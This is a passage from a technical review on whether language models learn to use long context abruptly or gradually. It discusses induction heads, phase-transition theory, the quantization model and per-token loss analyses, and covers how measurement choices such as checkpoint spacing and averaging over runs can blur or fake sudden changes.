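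A rise that occurs over a two- or threefold increase in training is narrow, equivalent to δ = 4 or more on the first section's onset curve. The rise in the larger models could be even narrower, because their checkpoints were a factor of two apart. The small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, which is often enough to measure the width of their rise.

To test whether induction heads cause the jump, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that attention could find each position by the preceding token as well as by the token at that position. This supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so a single layer is enough for copying. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all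 of the benefit that the score measures. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the jump appear together.

The abrupt rise in the score can come from heads that each form gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed copying behaviour gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the model as a whole.

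### One jump for 450 lags

The score is the difference between the losses at the 500th and 50th tokens, which have 499 and 49 tokens before them. It is therefore a sum of differential losses, equal to the combined benefit of lags 50 to 499. Each of these 450 lags contributes less than a thousandth of a nat on average, far too little to see individually. The score jumps because many of them start to help at about the same time.

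This is hard to explain if each lag has its own data threshold. Based on the correlations measured in TinyStories, the threshold for lag 500 would be about 58 times the threshold for lag 50. Even if the benefit of each lag arrived in a single step, the steps would be spread over that 58-fold range of data, while the observed rise took only a two- to threefold increase. The comparison is rough because the TinyStories measurements stop at lag 200 and the models were trained on other text. But the gap is large, and copying offers a simple explanation for it.

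The signal-to-noise argument treats each lag separately, but learning to copy requires much less evidence specific to any one lag. A name repeated after 60 tokens and a line of code repeated after 400 are both evidence for the same rule, so the model can pool evidence from every repeat at every lag. A threshold calculated from token-pair correlations at one lag does not account for this pooling.

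Copying does not work equally well at all distances, however. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models see a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Ordinary transformers predicted the repeat less well the farther it was from the original, even within the context length they had trained on. The benefit from context may therefore still grow at different rates at different distances after the copying heads have formed.

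### What determines when the heads form?

The timing depends strongly on how training divides up the text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, with between 4 and 512 windows in each update and between 4 and 2,048 tokens in each window. To find when copying began, they gave the models random sequences repeated twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that copying would predict. They took the first bend in the curve for the best head as the starting point. Adding publicly available models of up to 7 billion parameters, they obtained this formula for the number of updates U:

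U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size (the number of windows per update) and C is the context size (the number of tokens per window). Multiplying U by B × C gives the number of training tokens:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy a little, because both counts include the same factor B × C. Model size made no significant difference. The formula gives these values for some of the settings they trained:

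| Windows per update | Tokens per window | Updates before heads form | Training tokens before heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With windows of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 16 to 512 windows per update makes the model process about nine times as much text before the heads form. If the heads formed as soon as the text contained enough evidence for copying, this amount would not depend on batch size. The large-batch runs must therefore have had enough text long before they started to copy, but too few updates. The position of the jump in a single run is thus not a data threshold in the sense of P*_n. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) similarly finds that the speed at which copying develops does not depend on the number of tokens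 trained.

The formula may not apply to every training setup. Olsson and colleagues trained small models with windows of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. For that setup the formula gives roughly 370 million tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion. The windows were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues used in training, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could have delayed the heads. The formula also marks only the start of the rise, whereas the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens covers the whole rise.

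A longer context window can either delay or speed up the formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before an induction head appears in a minimal copying task grows as the square of the context length. In the web-text experiments, however, the heads formed after fewer updates when the window was longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with the artificial recall task of Zucchet and colleagues. A longer window makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens per update, and these two effects appear to outweigh the added difficulty.

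The abruptness of the rise depends partly on how much repetition the training text contains. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of windows that contained a repeated token pair from 30 to 100 per cent. More repetition made the rise steeper but did not significantly change when it started. At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed.

They then trained 60 models on synthetic text, varying how often a token A came up again after an earlier "A B" and how reliably B then followed. When a tenth of the tokens were such repeats of A, heads formed if B followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not if it followed 10 or 20 per cent. Reliability mattered more than frequency. If B rarely follows A a second time, copying usually gives the wrong answer, so a model gains little from learning it.

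### Copying as a phase transition in the amount of data

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a sharp threshold in the amount of data for the previous-token head, the simpler half of the circuit. In the paper's task, each sequence has L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V, and a network with one attention head must output the previous token at each position. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

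Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable given the P sequences and a preference for small weights, rather than following training step by step. They describe the pattern with two numbers, one for how much the head attends evenly to the whole sequence and one for how much it attends to the correct position.

With softmax attention, which most language models use, the most probable pattern switches abruptly from even attention to copying as training data increases. The penalty for moving away from even attention rises steeply at first and then flattens, while the improvement in fit starts small, so a half-formed copying pattern is less probable than either even attention or a well-developed copying pattern. More data makes copying more probable until it overtakes even attention, and the most probable pattern then changes without passing through the states in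 between. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

The number of sequences at which it happens is approximately

P* ∝ L × ln²(L) × V/(V − 1) × (1 + √(1 + 4k(V − 1)/ln²(L)))

where k is a constant that depends on how strongly the theory penalises large weights in different parts of the network. For small vocabularies this grows roughly as L × ln²(L), so going from 25 to 50 tokens per sequence about triples the number of sequences needed. If V is much larger than ln²(L), as in a language model, the formula implies growth of roughly L × ln(L) × √V.

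Linear attention, a simplified version that leaves out the softmax, learns the same task differently:

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Attends evenly to all tokens | Makes no use of the context |
| First change | Jump to copying, at about L × ln²(L) sequences | Starts attending evenly, at about V² sequences |
| Type of change | First-order transition | Second-order transition (continuous, with a kink) |
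| Second change | None | Gradual shift to copying, around L^1.5 × V^0.5 sequences |
| Type of change | – | Crossover |

The growth rates in the table apply when the sequence is long compared with the size of the vocabulary. Lavie and colleagues checked the predictions by training separate networks for each value of P. In their main softmax experiment, the loss dropped suddenly near 300 sequences, as predicted. The networks in that experiment, trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, agreed closely with a method that samples from the Bayesian solution. For linear attention, they kept only the runs that reached the best solution, since some got stuck in worse ones.

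This result is the strongest evidence for an abrupt gain from more data, because the jump occurs as dataset size increases and appears in both theory and experiment. It also shows that the text alone does not determine whether the gain is abrupt or gradual, because the two kinds of attention had the same data and the same token to copy, but one started copying abruptly and the other gradually.

It provides little evidence about thresholds for different lags. The token to be copied is always at lag 1, and L is the length of the whole sequence. The threshold grows with L because the head has more wrong positions to rule out. The network has no built-in preference for nearby positions, so the same calculation should give the same threshold for copying from 20 places back. In the signal-to-noise theory, by contrast, the threshold rises with the lag.

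This setting also differs considerably from that of a language model. The jump is exact only in the limit of long sequences and strong regularisation, natural text is not made of random tokens, and an induction head needs a second layer. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer transformer next, partly to find out whether the second layer changes the type of transition.

### How much of the gain comes after the jump?

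Judging by the in-context learning score, very little of the gain from context comes after the window in which copying circuits form. Olsson and colleagues report that the score gains more than 75 per cent of its final value during that window and stays roughly constant afterwards. But a constant score can hide further progress. If later training lowers the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token by 0.3 nats, the score stays the same, even if the whole improvement comes from better use of the first 49 tokens. Larger models gain most of their advantage over smaller ones within the first ten tokens of context, which the score does not measure. Olsson and colleagues add that reducing an already lower loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder and may depend on mechanisms that form later.

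Function-vector heads use examples in the context to identify the task being demonstrated. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads appeared later in training, and many of them started out as induction heads. Removing them greatly reduced the models' accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. Removing induction heads had little effect on that accuracy, but in the larger models it reduced the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function-vector heads did. A model can therefore get better at using context with little change in this difference.

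The jump also depends on which tokens the training loss includes. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They excluded from one model's loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, 31.7 per cent of the total. After 5,000 steps, this model predicted repeated random tokens with 13 per cent accuracy, against 94 per cent for the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random barely harmed copying.

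The ordinary model showed the familiar jump when Şahin and colleagues calculated the score over all tokens. When they used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the jump disappeared, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly. The abrupt part of the gain therefore occurred only on repeated text, at least for these models and positions.

The other benefits of context did not require the jump either. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing examples for other countries. When the answer was kept out of the examples, the two models started to solve these tasks at similar points in training. By the end, the model trained without the copyable tokens had an average accuracy of 22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the other model.

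## Is the smooth average made of abrupt changes in single tokens?

Şahin and colleagues found no jump in the benefit from context when they tested text that a model could not copy. The benefit could still have jumped for individual tokens, because an average over many tokens can be smooth even if the benefit for each one changes abruptly.

Take 100 tokens in a test text, each with 3 bits of loss that a model could remove. Number them from 1 to 100, and suppose token j loses all 3 bits at once when the training text reaches (100/j)² billion tokens. Token 100 jumps at 1 billion, token 50 at 4 billion and token 25 at 16 billion. The average then stays close to a power law:

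| Training text P (billions of tokens) | Tokens that have not jumped | Average removable loss (bits) | 3/√P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 70 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 49 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 35 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Each jump moves the average by only 0.03 bits. But 100 tokens that each improve gradually, following 3/√P, would give almost the same average.

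Intermediate cases are just as hard to tell apart. If each token follows the first section's gradual curve instead of jumping, and the pattern of switching times continues far beyond the table in both directions, the average still falls as 1/√P. The slope is the same because it depends on when the tokens improve, not on how abruptly each one does. The average is 3 per cent higher than with jumps when δ = 4, where each token's main fall takes a threefold increase in data, and 57 per cent higher when δ = 1, where it takes an 81-fold increase.

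### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They conjectured that what a model learns consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. In this theory, the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model learns the skills from most to least common, its excess loss after n skills is proportional to n^(−α).

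They also assumed that every skill takes the same number of training examples to learn. If a skill takes 100 examples and helps predict one token in 10 million, the model needs about 1 billion tokens of text to learn it. The excess loss then falls with dataset size P as P^(−α/(α+1)), the same form as for grammar rules of unequal frequency in the Random Hierarchy Model. The amount of text needed to learn a skill depends on how often the skill is useful, not directly on distance. If the skills that use lag 20 differ widely in frequency, the benefit from lag 20 grows gradually even though each skill is learned all at once.

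Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks had power-law frequencies with α = 0.4, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly around a different dataset size, roughly in order of frequency, with the most frequent first. The average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponent of 0.29.

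The evidence from language models was less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues called the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. If predicting a token requires many skills, the loss on it would fall in many small steps, so its curve could be as smooth as an average over tokens.

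This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an abrupt curve counts as one skill and a gradual curve as many skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume a smooth process. They also warn that some sharp drops could be noise, and say that several runs at each model size would be a better test.

The theory's predicted exponents only partly match measurements. It predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger one (0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that these quanta often do not match interpretable skills, and that the theory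 treats skills as independent. In a variant from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so there are no jumps.

Researchers still use the original version as a working assumption. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for repeated text, because further passes over a corpus add no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to work out how the loss falls with data when an architecture can express some tasks but not others.

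### Fitting one drop to each token

Wang and colleagues looked for the jumps directly, in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text and fitted every token's curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the variable on the horizontal axis, which can be training steps, data or model size. The fitted loss starts on a high plateau, falls, and ends on a lower plateau at ℓ_post. The centre τ, called the learning time, is where half of the fall is complete. Δ is the height of the fall. The steepness λ sets its width, since going from 10 to 90 per cent of the fall takes 4.4/λ units of a. The fit also allows Δ to be negative, because models sometimes get worse at predicting a token.

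The rate at which this curve falls is a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ, with a peak of Δλ/4 and an area of Δ. The total loss is the average over tokens, so the rate at which it falls is the average of all the pulses. To find out what gives the total its shape, Wang and colleagues replaced every token's pulse with one shared average pulse g, shifted to that token's learning time:

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

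p(τ) describes how the learning times are spread along the axis. The integral is a convolution, which adds up the shifted pulses that overlap at each point. If the average fall is 0.8 and 2 per cent of tokens have their learning times in each unit of a, the total loss falls by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 per unit.

Wang and colleagues first analysed real text from their run of 300 billion tokens. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, approximately following a power law. When they sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the groups' pulses had very similar shapes. The convolution closely matched the measured slope of the total loss. They repeated the analysis on a 19-million-parameter model with different mixtures of training text and two tokenizers, and the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variance in the slope.

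Before turning to real text, they had run a controlled test on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of as a power law, while the loss on individual answers dropped within a fairly short period. This is good evidence that the spread of difficulty in the data can shape the total loss curve. However, individual drops are much easier to see in this test than in ordinary text because each arithmetic problem has a single correct answer.

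### The dataset-size axis

The most relevant experiment for data thresholds consists of 50 runs on budgets of 1 to 35 billion training tokens. It used a 290-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings at each budget and combined the best results into a single curve of validation loss against dataset size.

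They then fitted a sigmoid to each validation token's loss as a function of dataset size. Again, many tokens were learned at small dataset sizes and few at large ones. Combining these learning times with the shared pulse closely reproduced the slope of the total loss curve. Describing each token's loss as a single drop therefore works for separately tuned training budgets as well as for checkpoints from one run.

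A larger budget also meant more training, so the experiment does not separate a shortage of text from a shortage of training.

The resolution is also limited. The 50 runs include the search for good settings, so the number of distinct budgets is probably well below 50. If there were ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each would be about 1.5 times the one before, and a token that improved over a 10 per cent increase in data would look the same as one that needed a 40 per cent increase. Ten points would also be too few to check the fit of a sigmoid well, since it has four parameters. The training settings may also change between budgets, which would add noise to the loss on a single token.

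The limited range of budgets can also make a gradual improvement look more abrupt. Consider a token whose benefit follows the gradual curve with δ = 1, centred at 5.9 billion tokens, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. It has 14 per cent of its benefit at 1 billion tokens and 86 per cent at 35 billion. Both plateaus are free parameters, so the fit can treat the part of the rise within the range as the whole rise. A token that needs an 81-fold increase in data could then appear to complete its improvement within a 35-fold range.

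### Tokens that need more context come later

Wang and colleagues also compared each token's learning time with its dependency length, the shortest context that recovers 90 per cent of the performance reached with the full context. For "cello" in the first section's example, this length would be nearly thirty tokens. The mean learning time rose steadily with dependency length, up to the group of tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

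This result extends the ordering that Michaelov and colleagues found for n-grams of up to five tokens to much longer contexts. Wang and colleagues also measure the order on the tokens themselves, so it does not depend on comparing the model's predictions with n-gram counts. But they describe it as an order of learning during training and do not report the same comparison for the dataset-size experiment. The result therefore supports an order in which models learn to use longer contexts, but doesn't establish how much text each context length requires.

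Distance may not be the only reason tokens with long dependencies are learned later. Rare tokens were also learned later than common ones, and code was learned later than books or general web text. A variable name in code can depend on a definition hundreds of tokens earlier, and the name itself may be rare. If many tokens with long dependencies are like this, part of the trend comes from their rarity or from the type of text. Comparing tokens of similar frequency within the same type of text would show how much of the trend remains.

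The dependency length also depends on what the model has learned. If a model never learns to connect "cello" with "cellist", the earlier word does not improve its prediction, so a short context works nearly as well as the full one and the token counts as short-range. The groups with long dependencies therefore contain tokens for which the model already uses distant context, and may leave out many for which it could learn to.

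A later mean learning time does not show whether the benefit from long context appears abruptly. In a hypothetical example, the tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context have a mean learning time of 20 billion training tokens. If their learning times are spread evenly between 19 and 21 billion, the share learned rises from 10 to 90 per cent with an 8 per cent increase in data. If they are spread evenly between 5 and 35 billion, the same rise takes a fourfold increase in data. In both cases, the model could learn each token abruptly.

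To measure the rise for each context length, we would need the full spread of learning times in each dependency group and the steepness of the individual drops. Wang and colleagues compare steepness only between types of text. The median λ ranges from 0.264 for English knowledge text to 0.358 for code, so a typical drop is about 36 per cent wider for the knowledge text. Even with those figures for each dependency group, we would have to convert the width into a ratio of dataset sizes, because a fixed width in tokens is a smaller ratio at larger token counts.

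### How much does a good fit prove?

A sigmoid can fit a gradual curve well. If λ is small and Δ is large, the middle of the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and far to the right of its centre it is almost an exponential decay. A close fit therefore doesn't show that a token's curve changed abruptly. The evidence for an abrupt change depends on the fitted width and on whether the data include both plateaus.

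The shared pulse is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every sigmoid has the same bell-shaped pulse apart from its height and width, so the average pulses should look similar once the fitted curves are lined up at their centres. Reconstructing the total loss does not test the pulse's width either. In the example with a fall of 0.8, the total falls at the same rate whether the pulses are narrow or wide, as long as the learning times are spread evenly over a range much wider than the pulse.

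Noise can also produce step-like curves. Fluctuations in a token's loss may persist from one checkpoint to the next, because most of the model's parameters change only slightly in between. The extreme case is a random walk, where each change adds to the last. A random walk contains no learning event, yet half a cosine wave, an S-shaped curve much like a sigmoid, explains 61 per cent of its variance on average.

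Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the changes in single tokens are not pure noise. They trained three models from different random starting points, and in the examples they present, the loss on the same token fell at similar times in all three. However, they chose the examples in their larger collection for their strong signal, so the pattern may be less clear in typical tokens. The published measures of the reconstruction's accuracy also use the slope of the total loss, which averages away the errors on single tokens.

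Another problem is that a sigmoid has only one drop. Suppose the loss on "cello" falls from 13 to 7 bits when a model learns which words tend to follow "her", and much later from 7 to 3 bits when it starts to use "cellist". A single sigmoid will either fit the first, larger drop or stretch across both, so the fitted learning time will probably be too early for the use of distant context. This error would make the fitted times of long-range tokens too early, so it does not explain why tokens with longer dependencies appear to be learned later. But the fitted time and width may describe something other than the use of longer context.

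*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* describes a similar experiment but reaches a different conclusion. It reports the loss on individual validation tokens for OLMo-2, an openly available language model, trained on several amounts of data. The loss curves were noisy and had no obvious shared form, and power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. A smooth power law appeared only when the loss was averaged over enough tokens. Both studies attribute the smooth average to combining tokens whose loss curves differ, but they disagree about whether the loss on a typical token drops abruptly.

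The slow power law from the softmax, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in toy models, is another reason to expect gradual curves for some tokens. If a model can eventually predict a token with near certainty, its predictions of that token might keep improving long after it has learned what determines the token.

Fitting both kinds of curve to the same tokens could settle the disagreement, by showing which better predicts held-out checkpoints or the same tokens in a second run. Wang and colleagues have released a million token trajectories from their training-step experiment, which would be enough for the held-out checkpoint test across training steps.

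They also used the learning times to choose training data. They gave more weight to samples with many tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000. The validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture. This suggests that the fitted times reflect when a token can be learned, but it doesn't show that the token is learned abruptly, because a gradual curve also has a period when it falls fastest. In a second experiment, they predicted the future loss on each sample with a power law instead of a sigmoid and obtained a similar speed-up of about 12 per cent, so the benefit does not depend on the drops being abrupt.

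### Breakthroughs hidden inside a token's loss

A smooth curve for one token could itself be a sum of several abrupt changes, as Michaud and colleagues supposed for polygenic tokens. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method to separate them, called POLCA:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the directions in which small changes to the parameters make the loss curve most strongly. Together, these directions should capture most of the movement during training.
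2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from the model's movement in that direction.
3. For each direction, group the tokens whose estimated contributions follow similar curves over time.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a small transformer to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. Only 51 per cent of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group found with POLCA. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had what they call a hidden breakthrough, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

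They then trained a model of 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next token was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the loss along one direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

The definition of a breakthrough is fairly weak. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate it where a curve's rate of change shifts most, and count it as hidden if this happens, on average, after the total loss has flattened. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the count doesn't measure how abrupt the shift is. They also discarded tokens whose loss rose along a given direction. This removed, on average, more than half of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and makes it easier to find groups with a clear drop.

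A sudden change along one direction also does not necessarily improve a prediction suddenly, because a token's ordinary loss combines the effects of all directions, and a drop along one can coincide with a rise along another. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the Wikipedia tokens by ordinary loss, they found no breakthroughs except very early in training. If the loss on many tokens had dropped together later, this method should have put at least some of those tokens in the same group. Drops at scattered times would be harder to detect this way, so the result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' account. But it is evidence against large groups of tokens improving abruptly at the same late stage, at least in a model of this size.

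## Which measurement choices make a sharp and a gradual change look alike?

When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the n-gram curves from TinyStories and WikiText, the curves for different context lengths collapsed onto a single curve. This would have happened whether the model learned to use each lag all at once or gradually.

Take the jump first, in units where H_n − H_inf = n^(−γ) and the data threshold for lag n is n^(2β). A model trained on P tokens then has a loss L_n equal to the conditional entropy at n or at its horizon, P^(1/(2β)), whichever is shorter:

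L_n − H_inf = n^(−γ) × max(1, x^(−γ/(2β))), where x = P/n^(2β)

Here x is the dataset size divided by the threshold for lag n. If we multiply both sides by n^γ, the right side depends only on x, so the curves for all n coincide exactly.

Now let f be any smooth onset function that all lags share. Each lag m up to n adds a shortfall, which is its full benefit, about γm^(−γ−1), times the unrealised share, 1 − f(P/m^(2β)). Writing m as a fraction u of n and replacing the sum with an integral gives

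n^γ × (L_n − H_inf) = 1 + γ ∫ u^(−γ−1) × [1 − f(x/u^(2β))] du, for u from 0 to 1

The right-hand side again depends only on x. Cagnetta and colleagues derive their collapse in this general form, which includes the step as one case.

The integral is finite only if δ, the exponent that sets how fast the shortfall shrinks, is larger than γ/(2β). Otherwise the shortest lags dominate and the curves no longer collapse under this rescaling. A good collapse is therefore evidence against very slow learning within the horizon. The slope of the loss curve tests the same condition, and it also cannot distinguish a sharp change from a gradual one.

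The two shapes differ only in how round the bend is. With the TinyStories values (γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88), the rescaled loss n^γ × (L_n − H_inf) is:

| Dataset size as a multiple of the threshold | f is a step | f(x) = x/(1 + x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

Even this overstates the visible difference, because the theory does not fix the constant in the threshold. Raising the step curve's threshold by 36 per cent makes the sloping parts of the curves coincide and leaves a gap of at most 13 per cent, at the bend. For a sharper onset with δ = 4, the largest gap is about 3 per cent, which someone judging a collapse by eye could easily miss.

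### Neighbouring lags overlap

The bend is hard to interpret because the benefits from many of the lags that contribute to L_n are rising at once. With f(x) = x/(1 + x), each benefit takes an 81-fold increase in data to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its full value, but the threshold for lag 2n is only 3.4 times that for lag n. Lag 2n is therefore already at 23 per cent when lag n reaches half its full benefit, and lag n is only at 77 per cent when lag 2n reaches half.

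If the horizon is at lag 20, every lag from 6 to 69 is between 10 and 90 per cent. Even with δ = 4, the range covers lags 15 to 27. A lag never switches on without its neighbours also changing, whatever the dataset size.

Truly abrupt jumps would also be hard to separate. On TinyStories, the thresholds for lags 10 and 11 differ by only 18 per cent, and those for lags 20 and 21 by 9 per cent. Jumps this close together look like gradual change unless experimenters train models at very closely spaced dataset sizes.

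The differential loss, L_n − L_(n−1), isolates one lag. Pooling several lags to get a stronger signal can again make abrupt changes look gradual. If lags 11 to 20 each switch on in a single jump, their combined benefit, L_10 − L_20, still takes a 2.6-fold increase in data to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the same as a single lag with a smooth onset and δ = 4.5.

The differential loss is noisy because one distant token contributes so little. Cagnetta and colleagues reduce the noise by defining the differential loss as the difference in loss between two predictions of the same next token, one from n preceding tokens and one from the same tokens without the oldest. How hard the next token is to predict affects both losses, so it mostly cancels.

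Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the loss has a standard deviation of 3 bits across tokens, and the difference in loss between the two predictions has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. A paired comparison, which scores both predictions on the same million test tokens, then has a standard error of 0.0003 bits. Subtracting losses measured on two separate sets of a million tokens gives a standard error of 0.004 bits. If the full benefit of lag 20 is 0.02 bits, only the paired comparison can distinguish 10 per cent of that benefit, or 0.002 bits, from zero.

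### The data axis and the gaps between sizes

Improvement that looks steady when training tokens are plotted on a logarithmic axis can look like saturation on a linear one. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the Hunyuan-A13B model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on texts of 64,000 tokens fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training tokens, so each doubling brought about the same gain. Over a 16-fold increase in training tokens, about half the gain would come in the first fourfold increase, which takes up only the first fifth of a linear axis. On that axis, the same data look like a quick drop followed by a long levelling-off, and the paper describes the gains as gradually saturating.

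Plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm, the loss, distorts the vertical axis in a similar way. If the loss falls in a straight line from 6 to 2 nats, perplexity falls from 403 to 7, and 64 per cent of that fall happens while the loss goes from 6 to 5.

Wide gaps between dataset sizes can make a gradual rise look like a jump. For example, if an onset has δ = 4 and dataset sizes are a factor of four apart, a model at half the threshold has 6 per cent of the benefit and the next, at twice the threshold, has 94 per cent. With sizes a factor of two apart, successive models could have 2, 20, 80 and 98 per cent, and the rise would look gradual if the measurement error were well below 20 per cent of the benefit.

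Equally spaced checkpoints make early changes look sharper than late ones. If a run saves a checkpoint every billion tokens, successive checkpoints near 2 billion tokens differ by a factor of 1.5 or 2, while those near 100 billion differ by 1 per cent. When comparing onsets at different lags, each dataset size should be a constant multiple of the previous one, and that multiple should be small enough that several sizes fall within the narrowest rise of interest.

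Measuring checkpoints closer together helps only if their scores are steady enough. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained first on windows of about 4,000 tokens and then on windows of 32,000. With a constant learning rate, the scores of individual checkpoints fluctuated and were worse than those of models that had finished a run with a falling learning rate. Averaging the parameters of the last four checkpoints removed most of the difference.

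However, the averaging reduces resolution. In the run where Qiao and colleagues chose this method, they saved a checkpoint after every two training tokens per parameter. The average at ten tokens per parameter covers four checkpoints, so it includes the model as it was at four tokens per parameter. A sudden change in between would affect only some of those checkpoints, and its apparent timing and width could shift. At 50 tokens per parameter, four checkpoints cover only the last 12 per cent of training.

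### Averaging over training runs

Averaging over runs can make a sharp change look gradual if runs with the same training recipe jump at different dataset sizes. Suppose that each run gains the full benefit of lag 20 at a single dataset size, and that this size varies with the random starting point between 5 and 20 billion tokens, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average benefit over many runs then rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its full value over a threefold increase in data, even though each run goes directly from no benefit to the full benefit.

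In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, starting from hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped, but the mean rose much more smoothly because the share of successful runs changed gradually.

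They also varied the amount of relevant data. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of a 500-million-parameter language model in 80 random ways, then continued training each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most versions scored near zero. At 10 per cent the scores formed two clusters, and above 20 per cent all 80 versions scored around chance level or better. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not create them.

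A gradual change can also look abrupt. If experimenters train one model per dataset size and runs mostly either fail or succeed, a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next look like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a smooth or an abrupt scaling curve for the same task by choosing the random seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar randomness in ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. It reports that single runs improve sharply at random times, when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs. Averaging such runs can make a sharp change look gradual, so each run should be plotted separately and the width of its rise measured before averaging. The spread in timing between runs is also worth reporting, as a separate quantity.

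None of this work measured how much a particular lag helps prediction. No published n-gram curves show whether lag 20 becomes useful at the same point in separately trained models.

### The floor under the loss

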